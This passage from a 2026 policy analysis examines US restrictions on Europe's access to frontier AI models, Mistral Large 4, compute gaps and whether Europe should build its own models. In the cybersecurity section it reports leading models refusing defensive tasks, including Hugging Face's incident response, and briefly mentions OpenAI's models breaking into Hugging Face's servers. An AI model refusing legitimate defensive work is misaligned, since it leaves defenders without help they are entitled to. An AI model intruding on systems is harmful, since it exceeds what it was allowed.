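The pause applies to Americans as much as to Europeans, so it does not confirm Mensch's warning. It could still leave Europeans worse off if Anthropic gives new models only to selected partners in the meantime, as it did with Mythos, because American institutions have so far come first.

In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House had begun to dictate which companies got the latest models, a decision the developers had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). How a company becomes a "trusted partner" is unclear, as the title of The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests.

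The US administration completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in October, Conner (2026) could not tell whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. A European government that wants early access to the next Mythos therefore can't find out whether American policy allows it.

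So far, the US government's limits on general-purpose models have been brief. By 8 July, less than two weeks after the restricted launch of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had permission to release it broadly, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI had said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

### What the United States would give up

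A lasting ban would contradict the administration's own trade policy. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of the whole American "AI technology stack", meaning chips, data systems, models and applications. Under the programme it created, groups of companies put together packages for foreign buyers, and the government can support them with loans and guarantees. The aim is for other countries to build on American technology instead of Chinese. Kerry writes that the June directive badly undermined this strategy.

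Kerry compares it with Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance in 2013, when he was at the Commerce Department. President Obama assured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Kerry feared a catastrophe for American companies in Europe and elsewhere. The distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. But most European customers stayed with American companies, and European cloud providers kept losing market share at home. An American official could conclude that Europeans complain about such episodes but keep buying American services.

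The executive order also gives foreign customers no right to be supplied, since the packages must comply with US export controls. Since June, officials have continued to support both promoting and controlling exports. In a press release from 15 November, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted the world to adopt American technology "for legitimate commercial purposes" while protecting sensitive technologies. Neither aim guarantees Europe access to future models.

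The rule announced that day is better evidence than the wording. According to Morrison Foerster, it extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips would be diverted. No EU country is among them. But Singapore is a close security partner of the United States, so good relations do not protect a country that Washington regards as a diversion risk.

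American developers would lose money too. Training a model costs the same whether or not Europeans can buy access, so almost all the lost revenue would come out of the money available to train the next model. There seems to be no reliable public figure for Europe's share of OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, but many of those users pay nothing. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, earns about half its revenue abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a ban on sales to a market as rich as Europe would be hard to explain to investors.

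A developer would lose less revenue from a cut-off while chips are scarce. If it has more American customers than it can serve, it can sell them the computing capacity that Europeans no longer use. The revenue argument against a lasting cut-off is therefore strongest when the developer has spare capacity.

Washington could also avoid a general ban by licensing its allies as a group. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule did this, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the restrictions on favoured countries as almost nonexistent. Developers would welcome a similar scheme. Anthropic asked the government to give close allies priority in AI exports, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. However, the Biden rule's list of favoured countries left out most EU members.

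Washington could also bargain over membership. After the Trump administration dropped the Biden rule, the law firm Jenner & Block wrote in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* that new controls might give Washington leverage in trade talks. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to US companies. The EU has several such rules. There is no sign that he carried out the export threat against the EU, but he could make a similar threat about models.

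European governments may dislike a group's terms even when they are invited to join. Kerry notes that 24 governments have joined the Pax Silica declaration, a US-led effort on secure AI supply chains. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that the administration met opposition in November when it tried to upgrade an American-led AI alliance.

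### Europe's leverage

Europe could threaten to withhold something in return. Its strongest leverage is ASML, a Dutch company that has also invested in Mistral. ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC needs them to make Nvidia's AI chips. Without new machines, American AI companies would eventually run short of the hardware they need to train better models.

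China has shown that this kind of pressure can work on Washington. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to firms at least half-owned by companies on its blacklist. China responded in October with controls on rare earths, which carmakers and arms makers need. A month later the two governments reached a truce, and Washington suspended the new rule for a year.

Europe would find it harder to do the same. An embargo on ASML's machines would take months to hurt, because factories that already have them could keep using them until they needed spare parts or maintenance, while the United States can switch off a model in hours. An embargo would first hit TSMC and the South Korean chipmakers, which are not part of the dispute, and then Europe's own supply of chips. ASML also makes its light sources in San Diego, so Washington could stop it from finishing new machines.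 The decision belongs to the Dutch government, which has kept ASML from selling these machines to China since 2019 at American urging.

The EU has had a law against economic coercion since December 2023, which lets it respond with tariffs or limits on foreign services. But it applies only when another country uses trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change its policy. The United States asked nothing of Europe in June, so the EU could hardly have called the directive coercion. The law would be a much better fit for a threat to withhold models until Brussels changed its digital rules.

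Europe would also need the political will to use its leverage. The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals* cites a Politico report that EU leaders did not intend to confront Trump over the June order and wanted a "circle of trust" with Washington. Their leverage is probably more useful against a long ban than a short one, since few governments would risk a trade war over a model that may be available again in two weeks.

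### What happened with encryption

The United States has restricted exports of powerful software before and then given up. While strong encryption was on the Munitions List, American companies could not easily export it without weakening it. In the 1990s, Netscape made a version of its browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for foreigners. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every key would have taken 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as many attempts against the American version.

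The export version was too weak to be much use. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two supercomputers. Banks could not build online services on encryption that weak, so Brokat, a company near Stuttgart, sold German banks software that added full-strength encryption to the weakened American browsers. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

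American companies complained that the controls were handing this market to foreigners, and more than half the House sponsored a bill to relax them. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that an encryption program's source code was protected speech, although it later agreed to rehear the case.

The Clinton administration loosened its controls on encryption exports in steps. It let companies sell strong encryption to foreign banks in 1997 and to insurers and others in 1998. In January 2000 it allowed exports of mass-market products of any strength, after a technical review, to almost every country except those it accused of supporting terrorism. That October it dropped the licence requirement for most other encryption exports to the 15 EU members and eight more countries, including their governments.

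The treatment of AI models in 2026 is similar in some ways. Fable 5, which has filters, is offered worldwide, while only a few users can get the full-strength version, Mythos 5. The government again started with a list of trusted institutions. If the pattern holds, access will widen by type of customer and then by group of countries, largely because of foreign competition. Analysts at the risk consultancy RANE have already warned, in *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026), that limits on release and export could shift foreign sales to Chinese rivals.

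Foreigners could reproduce American encryption software much more easily than they can reproduce a frontier model. The mathematics of encryption was public, and a few good programmers could turn it into software that worked as well as the American original, so foreigners were bound to get it despite export controls. Building a frontier model takes secret methods and thousands of scarce chips, and customers have no copy of a closed model to keep using if they lose access. A control on closed models may therefore work for as long as the best foreign alternative is clearly worse. Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the American frontier, which is close enough to make a ban costly for American sellers. If that gap grew to several years, Washington could keep a ban in place at much less cost to them.

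The US also took several years to relax its export controls on encryption. Waiting from 1995 to 2000 was a nuisance for a bank, but a five-year wait would be the same as a permanent ban for a company that wants the best model of 2026.

### Delay, tiered access or a full ban

A delay is the most likely outcome, because delays have already happened several times and do the United States little harm. Governments want time to test a model and repair the flaws it finds, and developers are now asking for time too. The security reason for a delay also weakens as defenders strengthen their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, expect to move their own systems to the new encryption standards by mid-2027.

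Repeated delays can add up to a lasting disadvantage. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got Mythos 5 only after Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.1. If each model arrives about when its successor comes out, European users are always one version behind. A company that writes ordinary software could tolerate that, but it is a more serious problem for people defending a power grid against attackers who have the newer version.

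Tiered access comes next. It already exists for the models with the strongest hacking abilities, and it will probably last, because it gives the US government most of the security benefit of a ban while American companies keep most of their sales. It is uncertain how many other models it will cover. The machine builder in Augsburg would hardly notice if only specialised security models stayed in the United States, but it would notice if the government also restricted coding models, which use many of the same skills to write programs as to break into them. European governments and banks would probably get upper-tier access before small companies did, as in the 1990s.

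A full and lasting American ban is the least likely of the three. It would undermine the export programme, deprive American developers of a large market, leave those customers to Chinese companies and give Europe a reason to use ASML as leverage. The administration would impose a ban only if another aim mattered more to it, which might happen after a serious attack traced to a European customer or a political break with Europe. Such a break could come quickly but might not last. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland, then withdrew the threat within days.

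Mensch's scenario is less likely still, because it requires both the United States and China to stop supplying Europe. Each would gain customers and influence if the other withdrew, so an American ban would give China a good reason to keep publishing models. The most likely reason for both to stop at once is fear of their own technology. Chinese officials are as worried about models like Mythos as American officials are, and if each government decided that its next model was too dangerous to export, both could cut Europe off without any dispute with it.

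## Can Europe build models good enough to replace foreign ones?

Europe can already build a model good enough for much of the everyday work its companies give to American ones. It has not built one that matches the best American models, and its developers have far less compute. The best evidence for both points is Mistral Large 4 (ML4). Mistral released a preview on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, four days before Mensch spoke in Berlin.

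### What Mistral built

ML4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, its active parameters, for each token it reads or writes. It is a "mixture of experts", which means parts of it consist of parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only some of them. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, explains that ML4 uses 4 of 128 experts for each token, plus one that handles every token. The experts rarely correspond to subjects such as law or chemistry. Reports that give 52 billion active parameters, such as Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, also count the layers that turn text into numbers and back.

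This design saves a lot of calculation. At two operations per active parameter, ML4 needs about 98 billion operations for each token, compared with 2.1 trillion if it used all its parameters. That makes it faster and cheaper to run. heise's *Mistral 3* makes the same point about ML4's predecessor, which has the same design. The design doesn't save memory, because the next token may go to different experts, so the whole model has to stay loaded. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take about 525 gigabytes. Mistral's compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips, according to Stanciuc.

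This helps the machine builder in Augsburg, which would have needed 48 older chips to run two copies of the Chinese model Kimi K3 but needs only eight newer ones for two copies of ML4. If each newer chip rents for €5 an hour, the company pays about €350,000 a year instead of €1.26 million, and ML4 does better than K3 on programming tests.

ML4's licence is more restrictive than its predecessor's. Mistral (2025) released the previous model, Large 3, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use. Companies may also download ML4, change it and use it commercially, but Maier points out that offering it as a service requires a separate licence from Mistral. In a cut-off, a cloud provider in Cologne could not sell access to ML4 without Mistral's agreement. Mistral's own service is cheap at present. Its documentation lists prices of $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million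 output tokens.

Mistral trained ML4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. The work took two months and about 10 megawatts of power, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*, reported. Mistral does not seem to have published the number of operations, but the hardware gives a rough idea. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at a precision that developers commonly use for training. If it reached 30 per cent of that in practice, the total over 60 days, or 5.2 million seconds, would be

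3,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 5.2 × 10^6 = 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

Lower precision could double the figure, and the later training added some compute. Even so, ML4 probably falls well below the 10^26 operations at which the Biden administration wanted to control model weights. Its training compute is close to outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. ML4 is a much better model than GPT-4 because training methods have improved, but US developers have those better methods too, and more chips. Estimates for Grok 4, which the US company xAI released in July 2025, are around 5 × 10^26 operations, more than 30 times as much as ML4.

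### How it compares

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge into its Intelligence Index. The table gives ML4's results on the index and two specialised measures.

| Test | ML4 | Best Chinese model with published weights | Leading US model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index 5 (overall) | 26 | 32 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3) | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
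| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming) | 41% | 40% (GLM-5.3) | 61% (Claude Mythos 5.1) |
| Cyber Index (security) | 51% | 57% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | Not comparable, because leading models refuse some tasks |

The scores are from October and early November, and small differences mean little because the test set-ups may have differed. ML4's overall score of 26 comes from Maier, who used a slightly revised version of the index. The preview scored 38 on the previous version, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 64th of 225 models, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). The new version is harder, so the lower score doesn't mean the model got worse.

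Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that Mistral Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China on the old index, but was behind open models from four Chinese companies. On the new index, it is also ten points behind Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

ML4 was first known as strong in cybersecurity and weaker in programming. The Swiss IT magazine Netzwoche said so in an October headline (Netzwoche's *Mistrals neues KI-Modell ist riesig, glänzt in Cybersecurity* (2026)), but it was writing about the preview. Mistral then spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns to favour the approaches that work. ML4's score on Terminal-Bench, where models do programming jobs by typing commands, rose from 28 to 41 per cent.

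Mistral now calls ML4 the best open-weight model for programming, a claim that depends on very small margins. On FrontierCode, a private test of whether the people who maintain a program would accept a model's changes, Mistral reports 19.7 per cent for ML4, against 19.3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Artificial Analysis ran the test with its own software and got 28 per cent for a version of the same DeepSeek model and 46 for Claude Opus 5.5. The set-up evidently changes scores by much more than the 0.4 points separating Mistral from DeepSeek.

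The gap with the American models is clearer. In a blind comparison by the firm Surge, which Mistral published, graders preferred ML4's code to GLM-5.3's in 64 per cent of cases, but to Claude Opus 5.5's in only 22 per cent. A company that switched from Opus 5.5 to ML4 would get worse code most of the time, though the code would often still be usable. The preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. Mistral says the released version needs 47 per cent fewer tokens than GLM-5.3 on a set of programming tests.

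Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Nolan that ML4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber", but two Chinese models rank above it on Mistral's own chart of the Cyber Index. The index combines three tests of how well AI agents find and fix software flaws (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On one of them, in which a model must reproduce a real flaw and then repair it, the preview scored 82 per cent, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task, so the result is very weak evidence of which model is more skilled.

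But it does matter to defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, Hugging Face's staff asked Anthropic's Opus and Fable models to help them respond. According to Nolan, the models refused much of the work, and the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A European security team could now use ML4 for such work without depending on a Chinese supplier for updates.

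Europeans would probably miss the American models most in science. In Artificial Analysis' tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 63 per cent of 70 research tasks. The best model with published weights completed 13 per cent, and most such models scored under 10 per cent. A laboratory that uses AI to run its analyses would lose far more in a cut-off than an accounts department would.

### How many months behind

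No independent body seems to have estimated how many months Europe is behind, but there are estimates for open-weight and Chinese models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. For cybersecurity, it put the gap between open and closed models at six to seven months (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*).

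Public tests may overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind when the questions were public, but eight to ten months behind when they were secret. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the larger figure is more believable for new work. The paper also found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1.

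These figures all describe the best open or Chinese models, and ML4 is behind those in overall ability. A reasonable guess is that Europe is about a year behind the American frontier, with a smaller gap in programming and a larger one in science. If so, a company that switched to ML4 would have roughly what its American supplier offered a year earlier. Many companies were content with those models at the time, but their competitors abroad would have newer ones.

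### Compute and electricity

Europe's largest disadvantage is compute. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance they could measure across large AI computing clusters, and China had 15 per cent. Economists at the US Federal Reserve, using similar data, put the EU's share at about 5 per cent. The data covered at most about a fifth of the world's total, so these shares are rough, but the errors would have to be enormous for Europe to be level.

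Mistral's plans are large for a European company. ML4 needed 10 megawatts, and the company expected to have 50 megawatts of its own by the summer of 2026, Gerut reported. Mensch told French deputies in May that he wanted one gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, by 2029, and that even this would not be enough (Paperjam). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said her company had about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, so Mistral hopes to have about half that capacity four years later. OpenAI uses much of its capacity to answer users' requests, so the gap in training capacity is probably smaller, but a 10-megawatt cluster is still tiny by comparison.

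Public money has also bought some compute. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich near Cologne, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, six times as many as Mistral used for ML4, but Mistral would have to share it with climate researchers and physicists. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", with around 100,000 advanced chips each. One of these could train a model with many times ML4's compute, if a single developer could use it for months. Dividing the chips among dozens of universities and start-ups would be politically fairer, but it would produce many small models rather than a frontier one.

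Chinese developers' experience is more encouraging for Europe. At least in early 2025, good engineering made up for much of the hardware they lacked. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, in about two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export controls. This cluster was smaller and slower than Mistral's.

Europe has enough electricity for one or two large developers. According to Mensch, France has an average surplus of about nine gigawatts, so a one-gigawatt data centre would use about a ninth of it. Price and grid connections are harder problems. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that energy-intensive industries in the EU paid about twice as much for electricity in 2024 as those in the United States, and nearly 50 per cent more than those in China. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and over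 three times as much as the EU. The IEA estimates that the United States accounted for 45 per cent of global data-centre electricity use in 2024, China for 25 per cent and Europe for 15 per cent.

Mensch told the deputies that within five years AI might require far more power, nearly 400 gigawatts across Europe, at a cost of around €20 trillion. He was estimating the power needed to give everyone in Europe an AI assistant. The EU's power stations now produce about 310 gigawatts on average for all purposes. Europe isn't going to more than double its electricity supply in five years, but it doesn't have to in order to train a competitive model.

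### Money, staff and data

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to 商傳媒. The sum is almost twice what it raised a year earlier and large for a European start-up. But Mensch puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity at about $50 billion over five years, so the whole round would pay for roughly 7 per cent of the gigawatt he is targeting for 2029. The rest would have to come from lenders, further investors and customers. He expects a gigawatt to bring in around $20 billion a year, though only if enough people buy the service.

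Mensch said Mistral would spend about €1 billion on research and development in 2026. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on it in the first half of 2025, more than ten times as much per month. OpenAI can also draw on the spending of its cloud partners. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent around $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, mostly on data centres, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that such spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4 came out. Chinese companies spend less than American ones but more than European ones. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

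Mistral has about 1,000 employees and OpenAI has several thousand, but staff numbers matter less than compute. DeepSeek's report on V3 lists only about 200 contributors. A developer needs a fairly small group of people who know how to train very large models, and most of them work outside Europe. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at a leading AI conference and found that 42 per cent of the top fifth worked in the United States in 2022 and 28 per cent in China. Many of the Europeans among them work for American companies, as Mistral's three founders once did. Europe benefits from their experience when they return, but laboratories with more compute can usually offer them better pay and more interesting experiments.

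Data is probably Europe's smallest problem. Much of the training material is public text that developers anywhere can collect, and ML4 was trained on material in more than 160 languages, including every official EU language. European law makes collection harder by letting copyright holders forbid commercial developers to mine their works. Mensch complained to the deputies that data protection, AI and copyright rules require separate paperwork on similar subjects, but said Mistral managed with a compliance team of five. American developers also have legal costs, such as the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors over pirated books.

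American companies have an advantage in usage data. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, and their requests show OpenAI in detail what people ask and where its models fail. Many of Mistral's customers choose it so that their data stays on their own servers, where Mistral can't learn from it. Mistral partly makes up for this by working directly with customers. It says large firms in finance, manufacturing, shipping and other industries helped it train ML4.

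### The dependence on American chips

Mistral used American-designed Nvidia chips for ML4. "Today, there is no equivalent in Europe," Mistral's technology chief, Timothée Lacroix, told a conference in June, according to Gerut. If the US government wanted to stop a European rival to American models, it could bar Nvidia from supplying the chips. Its legal powers over chips are also much clearer than those over API access.

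Under such a control, anyone who already has a copy of ML4 and the hardware to run it could keep using it. But Mistral could not expand from 50 megawatts to a gigawatt, and within a few years its competitors would be training on chips several times as fast.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule came close to this for part of the EU. It would have capped imports by countries outside the top tier, such as Poland and Austria, at the equivalent of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, with some exceptions. That is more than ten times as many chips as in Mistral's training cluster, but far too few for a gigawatt data centre.

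Buying from another supplier doesn't help much, because the main alternatives to Nvidia, which are AMD, Google and Amazon, are also American. Huawei, a Chinese company, trained a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips in 2025, so large models can be trained without Nvidia. But the Financial Times reported that year that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia. The US government has also warned that using Ascend chips may break its export rules. A European company that bought them to escape American controls could face American penalties and become dependent on China instead.

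Several European companies design AI chips, including Axelera in the Netherlands and VSORA in France. Their chips are mainly for running models, which is easier than training them because it needs less communication between thousands of chips. Lacroix described the European designers as "up and coming" and said Mistral would probably use a good chip if one appeared. The British firm Graphcore built chips for training and raised about $700 million, but it could not win enough customers from Nvidia and sold itself to the Japanese group SoftBank in 2024.

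A European design would also need a factory. TSMC's new plant in Dresden will make coarser chips for cars and industrial machines. Intel makes much finer ones in Ireland, but it is an American company. If TSMC made the chip in Taiwan, Washington might still be able to block it, because US rules can cover chips made abroad with American tools or software. Washington used those rules in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. ASML's machines give Europe some leverage, but they can't replace Nvidia's designs or TSMC's factories.

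The quickest protection is to buy chips early. A European developer that already has 100,000 of them can train several generations of models even if deliveries stop. This costs billions of euros, most of which go to Nvidia, and the chips lose value every year, but no European chip design is likely to be ready sooner.

### World models from factories and cars

In Berlin, Tanja Rückert of Bosch and Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs recommended a narrower focus on world models. A robot can use a world model to predict the results of several possible movements and then carry out the best one. Engineers can also use these models to create test situations that would be dangerous or expensive to stage.

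Early results are promising but far from what a factory needs. In 2025 Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, followed by only 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms used it to pick up and move objects in two laboratories that were not in the training data. They succeeded 80 per cent of the time with a cup and 65 per cent with a box, and took about 16 seconds to plan each action. A production line cannot accept one failure in five, or wait that long. But Bosch could record 62 hours of data on one machine in a few days.

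Wayve, a British company that develops self-driving software, uses a world model to generate video from several cameras at once, including rare events such as another car suddenly cutting in. This lets developers test the software without waiting for those events to happen on a real road. But a generated scene can look convincing and still get the physics wrong, so developers also have to check the software on real roads.

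Europe has some strength in this field. Rombach helped to invent the method behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Black Forest Labs raised $300 million in December 2025. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs in Paris to build world models, and it raised about $1 billion in March 2026. These sums go further in this field than in competing to build the best general model, although the companies still train on American chips.

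Rückert's argument that Europe has valuable factory data is plausible, but competitors can collect their own. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world's total, while European factories installed about 85,000. European data is also split among competing companies that treat production details as trade secrets. A carmaker may let Bosch use recordings from its assembly line to improve Bosch's machines there, but it is unlikely to let a rival benefit from them.

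Even with a very good world model, the engineer in Augsburg would need a language model to write control software and check it for security flaws. Robots also often need a language model to understand instructions. The American start-up Physical Intelligence, for example, built its robot model π0 on PaliGemma, a small open-weight model from Google that handles images and text. European robot makers could do the same with a model they have already downloaded, since a robot does not need a frontier model to understand an instruction such as "put the blue part in the left-hand box".

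## Should Europe build its own models or rely on access to others'?

European executives and politicians were already arguing about this before Mensch spoke in Berlin. He had made his case in a LinkedIn essay, "Build or surrender", on 15 October 2026. A month earlier, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had said that Europe could profit from AI without developing the most advanced models. A European model would be useful insurance against a cut-off. But by a rough estimate, that insurance justifies a developer about the size of Mistral today, with much less compute than the gigawatt Mensch wants.

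### The case for building

Mensch called it "a fundamental mistake" to leave frontier models to the United States and China, according to *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). He compared this to the internet, where European companies built applications and left the platforms to others. They now pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year, he wrote. The consultancy Asterès reached a similar figure in a 2025 study for Cigref, an association of large French organisations.

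That sum is not simply a loss, because the companies got software that most of them presumably value at more than they paid. It also covers databases, storage and office programs, so it is weak evidence of what a European language model would save. A European developer would also pay much of its income to Nvidia.

His argument about ownership is stronger. Nobody owns the open protocols the internet runs on, but the owner of a closed model can raise the price, forbid certain uses or withdraw a version. According to the German site KIberblick's account of the essay, Mensch pointed to the June shutdown, which was decided outside Europe for reasons unrelated to Europe.

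Mensch rejected the argument, which many of his opponents would make, that Europe can rely on open-weight models. He said users who contribute nothing have no influence over what comes out next, when, or under which licence. "Dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence," he wrote. KIberblick agrees and applies the point to Mistral itself. When Mistral presented ML4 on 6 October, it promised the weights by the end of the month but did not name a licence. Customers had to wait for the terms, which were stricter than the previous model's.

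KIberblick argues that, for a company in Cologne, a model from Paris is still someone else's, just like one from San Francisco, and only the legal system differs. But that difference matters a great deal for the danger Mensch described. EU law lets most dual-use items move freely between member states, so the French government could not easily cut off a German customer.

Jarek Kutylowski, chief executive of the Cologne translation company DeepL, also wants Europe to build its own models, and told Politico that it needs "the whole value chain of AI". He gave the example of software engineering, where companies now spend some of their former salary budgets on AI models. Salaries paid in Augsburg largely stay in Germany, but fees for American models mostly leave the country. Mensch made a similar point on a talk show on 20 October, warning that Europe would get "leftovers" and have a "big trade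 balance problem".

Importing AI models is not harmful in itself. A machine builder that uses an American model to write control software more cheaply may sell more machines abroad. Imports become a problem when the supplier can keep raising the price because its customers have no alternative, so the case for Europe building its own models depends on how good the alternatives are.

The Chinese business site Huxiu also argues, in an essay on the dispute, that a frontier laboratory keeps researchers in a region, produces founders of new companies, and keeps the skill of training large models at its headquarters. If no European laboratory trained large models, the next founders would have to learn at American companies, as Mistral's founders did, and Europe could not quickly start again after a cut-off.

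### The case for buying

Max Junestrand runs Legora, a Swedish company that sells AI tools to lawyers. He thinks a competitive European frontier lab is unrealistic and sees Europe's opportunity in applications built on models bought from others. The earlier comparison of compute and money supports his first point. A law firm pays for a tool that finds the right clause in a contract, and Legora can switch the underlying model when a better one appears.

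A cut-off would badly hurt such a business, because an application built on the best American model would immediately get worse if the developer had to use a weaker one, while Legora's rivals in New York would keep the better model. Like Mensch, Junestrand has a commercial interest in his position, because Legora benefits if governments see buying access to others' models as normal and safe.

Reports in October said that von der Leyen leaned towards adoption, meaning the use of existing AI across the economy. She had said in her State of the Union speech on 16 September, "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology," adding that Europe could still draw the greatest value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, call this a major shift. In the previous year's speech, she described European AI as "crucial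 for our independence", according to heise online's *Resilience 2.0*.

She had already said in August that European businesses were adopting AI about as quickly as their American competitors and now had to scale up, in a speech quoted in The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026). Huxiu reports that Jim Hagemann Snabe, who advises the Commission on AI, also argued in September for concentrating on productivity.

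Von der Leyen did not say that Europe should stop building models, and a company can use American AI while Mistral trains its own. But public money and compute are limited. Her September speech, *State of the Union 2026 Address* (von der Leyen, 2026), also seems inconsistent. She warned of "too many dangerous dependencies" and said that Europe's fate must remain in European hands. Her examples were mainly Chinese raw materials and imported fossil fuels, which had cost Europe an extra €90 billion since the Strait of Hormuz closed. She did not explain in the speech why dependence on American models is safer than these.

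Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, took a position between the two. She told Soares and Jahangir that Europe does not need to win the race to build ever larger models, but needs enough technical knowledge of models and hardware to keep its advantage in applications. For example, someone has to judge whether a foreign model is safe for a hospital, and people who have trained large models are better at this.

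Others object to the race itself. On the day of Mensch's speech, the Berlin newspaper taz reported in *Digitalgipfel* that experts were advising Germany against an AI race, and looked at areas where the country could do well instead. In June, Atlantico's *Ne pas fracturer l’IA planétaire ?* (2026) had recommended that Europe give up on large consumer models and invest in industrial AI and world models, and Rückert and Rombach later made a similar recommendation in Berlin. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Caudron argues that most organisations need a useful model more than a powerful one, so Europe should run a "marathon" towards the best use of AI.

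Caudron also thinks the fear of domination is exaggerated. He argues that no superpower could use AI as a weapon against others without bringing down the entire world order. That may be true of an attack, but cutting off access is much milder. The United States barred all foreigners from two models in June without causing such a collapse. A government can also harm its allies unintentionally while dealing with another problem.

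Perhaps the best evidence for relying on others' models comes from a Mistral customer. According to Huxiu, the customer replaced Mistral's models with the Chinese models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, ran them on European servers and halved its costs. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch those copies off. But if many customers do the same, Mistral will have less money to train the next European model, and Europe will depend more on Chinese developers continuing to publish theirs.

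### What the insurance is worth

Mistral's models are weaker than the best American ones, so few companies would choose them for quality alone. A government might still want to pay for them, as it pays for oil reserves that it hopes never to use. The average value of such insurance is

chance that a cut-off begins in a given year × its length in years × loss avoided per year.

If export controls cut Europe off from US and Chinese models, people there could still use the open-weight models they had already downloaded. The benefit of having an up-to-date European model would be its advantage over those older models, which is much smaller than the total value of AI to Europe.

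A rough figure can start from the machine builder in Augsburg, for which changing models cost about 4 per cent of its spending on developers. The EU has about 10 million specialists in information technology. If each costs an employer €60,000 a year on average, 4 per cent comes to €24 billion. Other office workers use these models too, so suppose the whole loss is €50 billion a year and a current European model would halve it. If the chance of a cut-off is 2 per cent a year and it lasts two years, the insurance is worth

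0.02 × 2 × €25 billion = €1 billion a year.

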